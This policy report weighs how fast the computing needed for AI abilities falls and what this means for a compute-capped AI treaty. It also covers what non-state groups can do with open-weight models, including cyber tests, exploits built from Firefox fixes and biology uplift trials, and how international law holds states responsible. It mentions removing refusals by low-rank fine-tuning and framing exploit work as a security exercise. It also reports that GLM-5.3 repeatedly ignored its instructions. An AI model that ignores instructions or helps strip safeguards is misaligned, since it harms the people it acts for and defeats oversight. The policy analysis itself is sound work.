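If g is 3, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two, slightly above the MIRI draft's training cap. The computing needed halves about every seven and a half months. Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. The formula assumes that g stays the same from year to year and for training runs of every size, and both assumptions are doubtful.

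### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from better designs. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that at the scale of 2017 training runs, the transformer needed about 77 times less computing than the LSTM for the same result. Most of the later changes they tested cut computing by less than half. The savings from different changes also overlap. In their small experiments, multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

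Better data may matter more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with published recipes and public collections of web text from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the computing needed 12-fold and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 one came from a scrape of the whole web that a trained classifier had filtered for text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because they have enough capacity to take in worse text as well.

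Training after the main run also saves computing. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with roughly ten times the computing. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computing to run. Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it copied and took 3% as much computing to train, not counting the computing used to train the original.

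Cheaper chips lower the cost of training a model but not the number of FLOP required. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. GPT-2 cost OpenAI an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach attributes about a factor of ten of this drop to cheaper hardware and about a factor of three to fewer FLOP. Better use of the chips probably explains the rest. Falling prices do not loosen a treaty limit set in FLOP or H100-equivalents, but they let more people afford to reach it.

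### How fast the requirement falls

The usual estimate, that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (reported in Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because its data end in 2023 and it counts only the main training run.

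Newer estimates that include later training are higher and much less precise. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) looked for models that matched older ones with less training compute. They found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they called the method quite unreliable.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks the method deserves more trust. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measures how quickly the computing needed to match an ability others have already reached falls. This is the most relevant rate for a treaty, because followers can copy methods and distill the leader's model. For each of a series of test scores, Scher tracked the least computing any model had used to reach it. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 or about 60 a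 year, depending on the averaging method. After weighing other evidence, Scher expects a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A comparison of two Alibaba models makes the high figures easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much computing to train. At that pace, the computing needed for a given ability would fall 40-fold in a year, though the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run.

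Scher's results for how fast the computing needed to reach a single score falls ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which gives some reason to doubt them. A commenter objected to this spread and added that developers of newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests. But the same commenter forecast that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of 13 in a year, fairly close to Scher's 20.

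Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho acknowledges problems with such estimates. One of Ho's own papers wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which could have badly distorted its result. A tenfold annual fall would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the differences in design do not look large enough to explain that.

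Experiments with small models give much lower rates. Patel and Han found a factor of 1.57 a year, and Gundlach found 1.6 in the records of a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on fixed data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper chips and price competition.

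| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Main training run, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, at the size of large 2023 runs | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models, fixed data | 1.6 times |
| Patel and Han | Runs up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, without hardware gains | About 3 times |
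| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | About 10 times (2 to 400) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Treaty drafters should probably plan for a rate between 3 and 10. The small experiments leave out training after the main run, where much recent progress has happened. Scher's highest figures depend on a few models and on tests that developers can train for.

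### Do small groups benefit as much?

The low estimates come from small runs, which may be why they are low. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important savings grow with the size of the run. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a more demanding one. They extrapolate that advantage to 352-fold for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. A better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more data adds another factor of 3.7.

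These two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold total saving in computing between 2012 and 2023. In small runs, the total saving over the same period was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If an old invention saves more as runs get bigger, then growth in run size looks like a series of new inventions, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also notes. A developer who never does a large run gets little of this benefit.

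The evidence on both sides is fairly weak. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for such an effect and judged it negligible, but they fitted a statistical model to published results, which cannot show how an old design would have performed with more computing. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments, but with models of at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the LSTM trend to runs about 100,000 times larger than any they tried.

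If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a student with a laptop gains much less than the usual figures suggest. But a group with sixteen H100s isn't small by the study's standards, because it can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is fifteen times the size of run at which Gundlach and colleagues found the 3,360-fold saving. Even a single H100 could nearly reach that size in a year.

Their result is more encouraging for a training cap. If training runs stop growing, the savings in computing that come from growth stop too. Researchers would also struggle to discover new methods that help mainly in large runs, since these may look unimpressive in small tests. A low cap might therefore reduce g without any rule about research.

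### What the rate does to a treaty

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, the limit has to fall by the same factor so that an undeclared group would still need as long to reach that ability. If g is 3, the limit falls from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. By then the declaration rule would start to apply to powerful home computers.

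The same arithmetic shows how long it takes an unwatched group to meet a high computing requirement. Assume that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. Nobody knows the real number, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed this size, so the assumption describes an ability that has only just appeared at the frontier. The group can do 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is 1/500 of the requirement. It can build the model once g^t reaches 500, so t = log 500 / log g.

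| Fall per year (g) | 16-chip limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 10^26 FLOP falls to 2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 15.3 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 2.1 |

The wait depends only weakly on the assumed 10^26. If the ability took ten times as much computing, the group would wait about two years longer at g = 3. A single training run lasting several years wouldn't help much, because the group would be stuck with the methods it started with. At g = 3, the best length for a run is about eleven months.

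These waiting times apply only to a group that must train its own model. If a company publishes an equally capable model, the wait is the release lag, which has recently been three to ten months. The falling computing requirement becomes the main danger once governments have persuaded everyone to stop publishing such models.

### Who gets new abilities first

When a given ability requires less computing, the leading developers benefit as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new abilities.

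They illustrate this with a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed yearly budget. The laboratory is the first to train a model with a given ability. As methods and chips improve, first the company and then the individual can train one too, but by then the laboratory's models can do far more. In practice the gap may be even wider, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods to themselves.

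Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous abilities will appear first at a few large developers, where governments can look for them. Overseeing those developers can deal with the worst risks for a time and give others time to prepare before the ability spreads. A developer could, for example, use its better model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Such preparation works less well where attack is easier than defense. For example, if a model can help someone design a toxic agent, a somewhat better model may still be unable to find a cure.

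A training cap weakens this pattern because it holds back the largest developers while the access effect continues below the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the largest legal run would be only five times what sixteen undeclared chips can do in a year. Defenders would still have the strong models that predate the treaty, and many more chips to run them on, but they could no longer count on getting better models.

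The access effect is already strong for people who only want to run a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. If somebody publishes a suitable model, a new ability can therefore reach machines that no chip limit covers about a year after it appears at the frontier. A company may have trained that small model on a large cluster, so the finding doesn't show that people could train one at home. Small models may also do worse on unfamiliar work than their test scores suggest.

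### Restricting research

Governments can't keep lowering their limits for long, so Scher and colleagues want to slow the fall in required computing by restricting research on training methods. In the example above, cutting g from 3 to 1.2 would lengthen the wait from about 6 years to 34, while lowering the chip limit from sixteen to one would add only two and a half years.

Inspectors would rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The ban would be more useful early than late. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, a training run at the cap will produce a more capable model than it would today, potentially a much more capable one.

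Much of the knowledge is already public. For every year they studied, Patel and Han could use published recipes and public data, which no treaty can withdraw. The largest developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note. This secrecy slows outsiders for now, but it also builds up a stock of unpublished methods that can leak or leave with departing employees. Outsiders could therefore keep catching up for years after all new research had stopped.

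The number of people the ban must cover depends on where progress comes from. The MIRI team's estimate that only hundreds of people are critical is plausible if progress depends on rare inventions that must be tested in large training runs. But the estimate is much too low if progress comes mainly from better data, because many people know how to filter web pages and most of them have legitimate reasons to do it.

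Useful experiments can also be small. The GPT-2 contest runs on eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft would allow without a declaration. Participants have cut the computing needed about 30-fold from a starting recipe similar to the one used in 2019, and they document every record publicly. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, so the results probably overstate what a small group could contribute.

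AI systems now do part of the research themselves, and interviews with scientists will not reveal what an AI agent is doing on a private server. As one sign of the change, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding agent added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. Improving training data may be especially easy to automate, since an AI system can try many filters and test which one produces the best model.

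Nobody knows whether this will make g rise sharply. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would speed up without more people or chips if each one-point gain on Epoch's general index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the figure at 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it is rising. Tadepalli models a similar feedback loop and finds that it sustains itself in 49% of simulations, but warns against treating that share as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty in the model is how fast AI becomes more efficient, which is the kind of rate treaty designers would like to know.

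AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A group with sixteen chips would have to split them between running its AI researchers and running their experiments, which would probably leave it far behind a large laboratory. Declared data centers are a bigger worry because the MIRI draft lets their owners continue running existing models. Inspectors would have to distinguish an AI agent that is writing ordinary software from one that is looking for a way to train the next model with less computing.

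## What people and groups outside government can do with the models they can get

Once a model is public, people can run it as it is, adapt it, or train a new one instead. These activities require very different resources. A small criminal gang that can run almost any published model has no chance of training a new frontier model.

### Running, adapting and training

Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights. British testers allow a model 100 million tokens for one simulated attack on a company network, which would take Kimi K3 about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Training Kimi K2.5, K3's smaller predecessor, took nearly 280,000 times as much computation by Epoch AI's estimate, and would take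 sixteen H100s 29 years.

Adapting a model can take as little computation as running it. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than that simulated attack. Memory is the greater obstacle. Ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, including a record of recent changes, so Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. Most people avoid this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. This takes little more memory than running the model and is enough to change its behavior, for example by removing its refusals.

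Adding a difficult skill to a model takes skilled people as well as chips. Axios reported that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. This meant building the environments, devising a reliable way to score each attempt, and keeping the training stable. A company can hire people to do this work, but most gangs would struggle to.

| Who | Run a published model | Adapt one | Train a new frontier model |
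|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Small models at home, large ones on rented servers | Small changes, often shared online | No |
| Criminal groups | Yes, including the largest | Can remove refusals, rarely add hard skills | No |
| Terrorist groups | Yes, with one or two technical members | Mostly by downloading other people's versions | No |
| Well-funded companies | Yes | Yes, including large-scale practice | Only about a dozen own enough chips |

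Hobbyists matter despite their small budgets because they publish what they make, including compressed versions of large models that a terrorist cell with no engineers can download.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights would take at least 18 chips, just above the MIRI draft's limit of 16 for an undeclared cluster.

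The published model is a little bigger than that, at 1.56 terabytes to download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it needs at least 20 H100s. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which adds about 90 gigabytes, and Moonshot left some parts of the model at higher precision. A working system needs more memory for the text it is processing.

But the draft's limit is measured in computing power, and running a large model depends mainly on memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice as much as the H100. The newer B300 has about 288 gigabytes and counts as a little over two H100-equivalents.

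| Hardware | Memory | H100-equivalents | Can it hold Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.28 TB | 16 | No |
| 20 H100s | 1.60 TB | 20 | Barely |
| 12 H200s | 1.69 TB | 12 | Yes |
| 6 B300s | 1.73 TB | About 14 | Yes |
| 8 H200s | 1.13 TB | 8 | Only a compressed version |

Within ten days of the weights' release, QuantTrio published a compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. It stores most of the model at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and runs on one server with eight H200s, half the draft's limit. The server generates about 57 tokens a second for one user, or more than 800 in total when handling 64 requests at once. Anyone can repeat the conversion in about 40 minutes. However, the compression is severe and QuantTrio has published no tests of how well the smaller version works, so it may be noticeably worse at long, difficult tasks.

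Smaller models need much less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes and would fit comfortably on two H200s. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, estimates that home equipment costing roughly $6,000 to $9,500 can run the model, and argues that the model can carry out attacks with almost no human involvement. The price is plausible, but the claim about attacks needs better evidence, since the published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability mostly concern the full model.

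Many users will not own suitable hardware. They can rent a server by the hour or pay a hosting company per token, and the MIRI draft would let data centers keep selling both services. The memory limit Rahman suggested for hidden training clusters would make large models harder to run at home, but not on rented servers.

### What open-weight models can do in simulated attacks

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 indicates what an open-weight model could do in July 2026. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it six and seven times in ten.

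Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In a test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run an attacker's code, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. That is a serious ability, but the simulation favored the attacker. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The assessment was also preliminary, since the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests could be run, and the testers therefore estimated its overall hacking ability from the exploit test alone.

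The security firm Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports that the model could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in the same set. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none of the challenges.

That model was weak at building exploits, but GLM-5.3, which came out a month later, was good at it. Fasano and colleagues noted that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

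These models can also do things their users did not ask for. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular. A criminal who tells such a model to copy one company's files may cause damage well beyond that theft, and an amateur may not know how to stop the model.

### Exploits from published security fixes

People can also use open-weight models to attack widely used software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. In the days between, anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw, which used to take scarce expertise, and use it against people who still have the old version.

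In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's security fixes to build working exploits. They gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each time, it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

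To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. It diagnosed its own crashes and dropped approaches that failed. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the October 27 release, so the same approach should now be harder.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline setup. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but such a hacker might not have built that setup. But once someone has built it, they can share or sell it. A similar sum spent on attacking Chrome produced nothing, which suggests careful engineering still protects users, at least from this model with these instructions.

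GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of this work, no matter which company hosted it. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same.

An attacker with an exploit also has to bring people to the page, get something valuable from their files and avoid arrest. But criminals already know how to do those things, and many of them lacked the exploit.

### Incidents

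Public evidence of AI in real attacks mostly concerns closed models, because their providers can see what customers do. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently after money, had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skill. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and the attacker tended to abandon well-defended targets for easier ones.

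Both accounts come from companies that had access to technical evidence, though they chose what to publish. The accounts show AI letting one person or a small group attack many more victims, but not an unskilled attacker defeating strong defenses.

There is less evidence about open-weight models. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent here is the software that directs a model, and the model itself may have been closed. A foreign government could also have been responsible, so this is weak evidence about private groups.

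Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This shows interest, but not that anyone carried out an attack. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though this matters little to hackers who run the model themselves.

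After the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, federal officials said the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. It is not clear that the program gave him anything he could not have found with a search engine.

The lack of well-documented attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If a gang runs a model on its own server, no company has the logs. Investigators would usually see only the attack, which may look like the work of a competent person.

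### How much AI helps beginners with biology

The evidence on biological weapons differs between knowledge and laboratory work, which can make it look contradictory. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that companies could not rule out that their models would help novices, meaning that the companies had failed to prove the models safe. Two studies from the same month measured more directly how much models help.

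In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave beginners sets of written and computer-based problems relevant to biological security. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were probably not using them well.

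*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, tested the question in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

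So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but its result makes a very large one unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Open-weight models reached the general level of those models by the spring of 2026, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a beginner could get from a downloaded model at that time. Models have improved a lot since then, and a trial with the best of them might come out differently. The result for beginners working alone is also a poor guide to what a group with one trained biologist could do, since the biologist might know enough to make much better use of the advice.

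### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of advice

A model can give instructions, find errors and answer questions at any hour, but it does not supply the materials, equipment or hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. It also cannot easily get a group of people to keep a secret and work together competently for years.

The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Few terrorist groups have had its advantages. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It owned land and companies through which it could buy supplies, and the police left it largely alone for years.

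Aum Shinrikyo's biological program killed nobody. Members tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and they released what they had made on several occasions. The anthrax was a vaccine strain harmless to people. The chemical program went further and cost about $30 million by one common estimate. Aum built a plant to produce the nerve agent sarin by the ton, but it never worked properly. The sarin that members did make killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and fourteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, counting those who died years later, and injured thousands.

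For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of the group. They found that Aum's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund its weapons programs but distorted how members developed and judged the weapons. They also stressed how much depended on knowledge gained through practice.

Some of Aum's failures were mistakes of knowledge that a good AI adviser might have caught. AI would have helped less with a leaking plant, a rushed schedule or a leader whom nobody dared to contradict. Good advice from a model therefore adds most to the danger from groups that already have people, money and a laboratory. Governments can still watch for many of the purchases those groups need to make, such as unusual equipment or synthetic DNA.

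### Why hacking is different

Most of these limits apply only weakly to hacking. An attacker needs no dangerous materials and can practice on a copy of the target's software. A failed private attempt costs a few dollars and injures nobody, so a model can try hundreds of times. The model can also do the work itself, while in biology somebody still has to carry out its instructions by hand.

A shortage of skilled people also used to limit hackers. Anthropic writes that few people were skilled at taking software apart, that this was historically the main obstacle to turning a security fix into an exploit, and that frontier models have largely removed it. Its Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but GLM-5.3's success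 with Firefox shows that the shortage is also easing for anyone who can download weights.

Hackers still need a way into a particular network and enough knowledge of it to cause the harm they want. No published test has shown an open-weight model doing anything close to shutting down a power grid for weeks, which is much harder than stealing a company's files. Defenders can use the same models and can repair a flaw for everybody at once. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, but take no position on whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

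### What is already outside state control

Private groups can already use models to automate attacks on weakly defended networks and to produce exploits for some widely used software. A criminal gang can rent the hardware needed to run them. Publicly available models that outscore many experts on written biology tests can also give advice on the subject.

Governments still have considerable control over the step from that advice to a weapon, because it requires laboratories and suppliers. How much control they keep depends on whether better models can make up for poor laboratory skills. The 2025 trial found little sign of this, and it should be repeated regularly with the strongest open-weight models.

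Criminals, terrorists and hobbyists still cannot build a new frontier model, even when hobbyists pool their computers. A gang that spent $10 million on H100s at the 2025 price would get about 320 of them. If it also had the engineers and hid the cluster from inspectors, it would need roughly 17 months to match the computing used to train Kimi K2.5. A frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips 25 years.

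## How states can be made to answer for private developers and publishers

The companies and individuals who build and publish models would not be parties to an AI treaty. International law has dealt with similar cases, such as private people making nerve gas and selling parts for nuclear programs.

### When a state is responsible for private conduct

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do but not normally for what private people do. The main exceptions are when private people act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts their conduct as its own.

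The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it treats private acts as those of a state. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States effectively controlled the operations in which they were committed. By that standard, China would not be responsible for a Moonshot model just because it had helped to fund Moonshot, and still less for a gang that downloaded the model.

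A state can, however, be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian waters of the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania liable, though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. Every state, it said, has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate the rights of others. Lawyers call this standard due diligence, and a state can meet it without succeeding in preventing the harm. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the court held that states must use "all means reasonably available to them", and that what this requires depends partly on how much influence a state has over the people involved.

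A country harmed by an open-weight model could try this argument against the publisher's government but would probably struggle. In China's case, it could easily show that the government had the means to act. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It would be harder to show that the government knew the release was dangerous, because countries have no agreed test for that. It would also be harder to show that the attackers used this model and not one of a dozen others. A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by having each government promise to pass particular laws.

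### The duty to pass criminal laws

When Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the early 1990s, making sarin was not itself a crime in Japan. The Japanese parliament banned it in April 1995, a few weeks after the group's attack on the Tokyo subway. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is meant to close this kind of gap. Article VII requires each member to forbid everyone on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to the state itself, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The penalties must also cover its nationals abroad. Each member has to set up a national authority, give other members legal assistance, and tell the treaty organization what laws it has passed.

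Under this arrangement, a person who makes a chemical weapon breaks national law, and a government that never passed the law breaks the treaty. American prosecutors used the US law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put toxic chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it didn't think Congress had clearly meant to cover such a local crime.

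Many governments have been slow to pass these laws. By the early 2020s, only about 120 of the treaty's 193 members had reported legislation covering all the basic measures. An AI treaty could still work for a while with gaps like these, because the companies that release strong open-weight models are based in only a few countries, but publishers could move to a country without such a law.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

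Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor where he worked in the 1970s and later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. From the late 1980s he also supplied the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private businesses. A Malaysian company made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, though it said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A trading company in Dubai arranged shipping, and engineers from Switzerland, Germany and South Africa contributed equipment and skills.

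In October 2003 American and British officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where inspectors removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A. Q. Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's government insisted he had acted alone, and its president pardoned him the next day. Many outside analysts doubted this account because Khan had run a state laboratory, but no international court ever ruled on Pakistan's responsibility. Malaysia, where the parts were made, had no export law that clearly covered them.

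UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member, whatever treaties it has joined. It bars states from supporting non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. They must secure related materials and maintain border and export controls.

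More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have since filed at least one report on what they have done. These reports mostly describe laws, not whether customs officers enforce them, and the committee that reads them cannot punish anyone. Malaysia passed a strategic trade law in 2010, six years after the resolution and seven after the seizure. The Council called full implementation "a long-term task" in 2011, and it has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

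The resolution shows that, within months of a scandal, the Council can require every country to regulate private people if its five permanent members agree. But it also suggests that laws on AI would take years to appear, while the release lag for open-weight models is three to ten months.

### What carries over to model weights

Governments could seize the Khan network's hardware, but they had much less success with its files. Swiss investigators found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to a family in the network, and the Swiss government had the files destroyed. International inspectors reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information had existed in electronic form, and nobody could be sure who else had a copy.

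Model weights are more like those designs than like centrifuges, but they are easier to use. A blueprint is of little value without a factory, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run a model. Arms control measures that depend on counting and destroying stocks therefore carry over to chips but not to weights.

The duty to pass criminal laws carries over much better. Khan's suppliers hid their work for well over a decade, whereas a company with a known address releases a strong open-weight model in a single public act, often on a date it has announced in advance. A law against unapproved publication would therefore have an obvious defendant. A clause modeled on Article VII could require each government to forbid everyone under its jurisdiction, and its nationals abroad, from publishing a model until an approved institute had tested what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

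Resolution 1540 might already apply to a few models. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons it covers. A state could list models that help design pathogens and then treat them as related materials. This would stretch the definition, and hacking would still fall outside the resolution.

### Where a government can intervene

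A government has the most control over a developer before release. It can require tests and delay or forbid publication, and if it acts in time, no copies will have spread. China already has part of such a system. Providers of public AI services there must file with the internet regulator, and 346 services had done so by April 2025, according to Compliance Week. This suggests that Beijing could extend its reviews from a model's content to its abilities. American law is less settled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects. Rules on release also don't address models that are already public, theft, or developers in countries without such rules.

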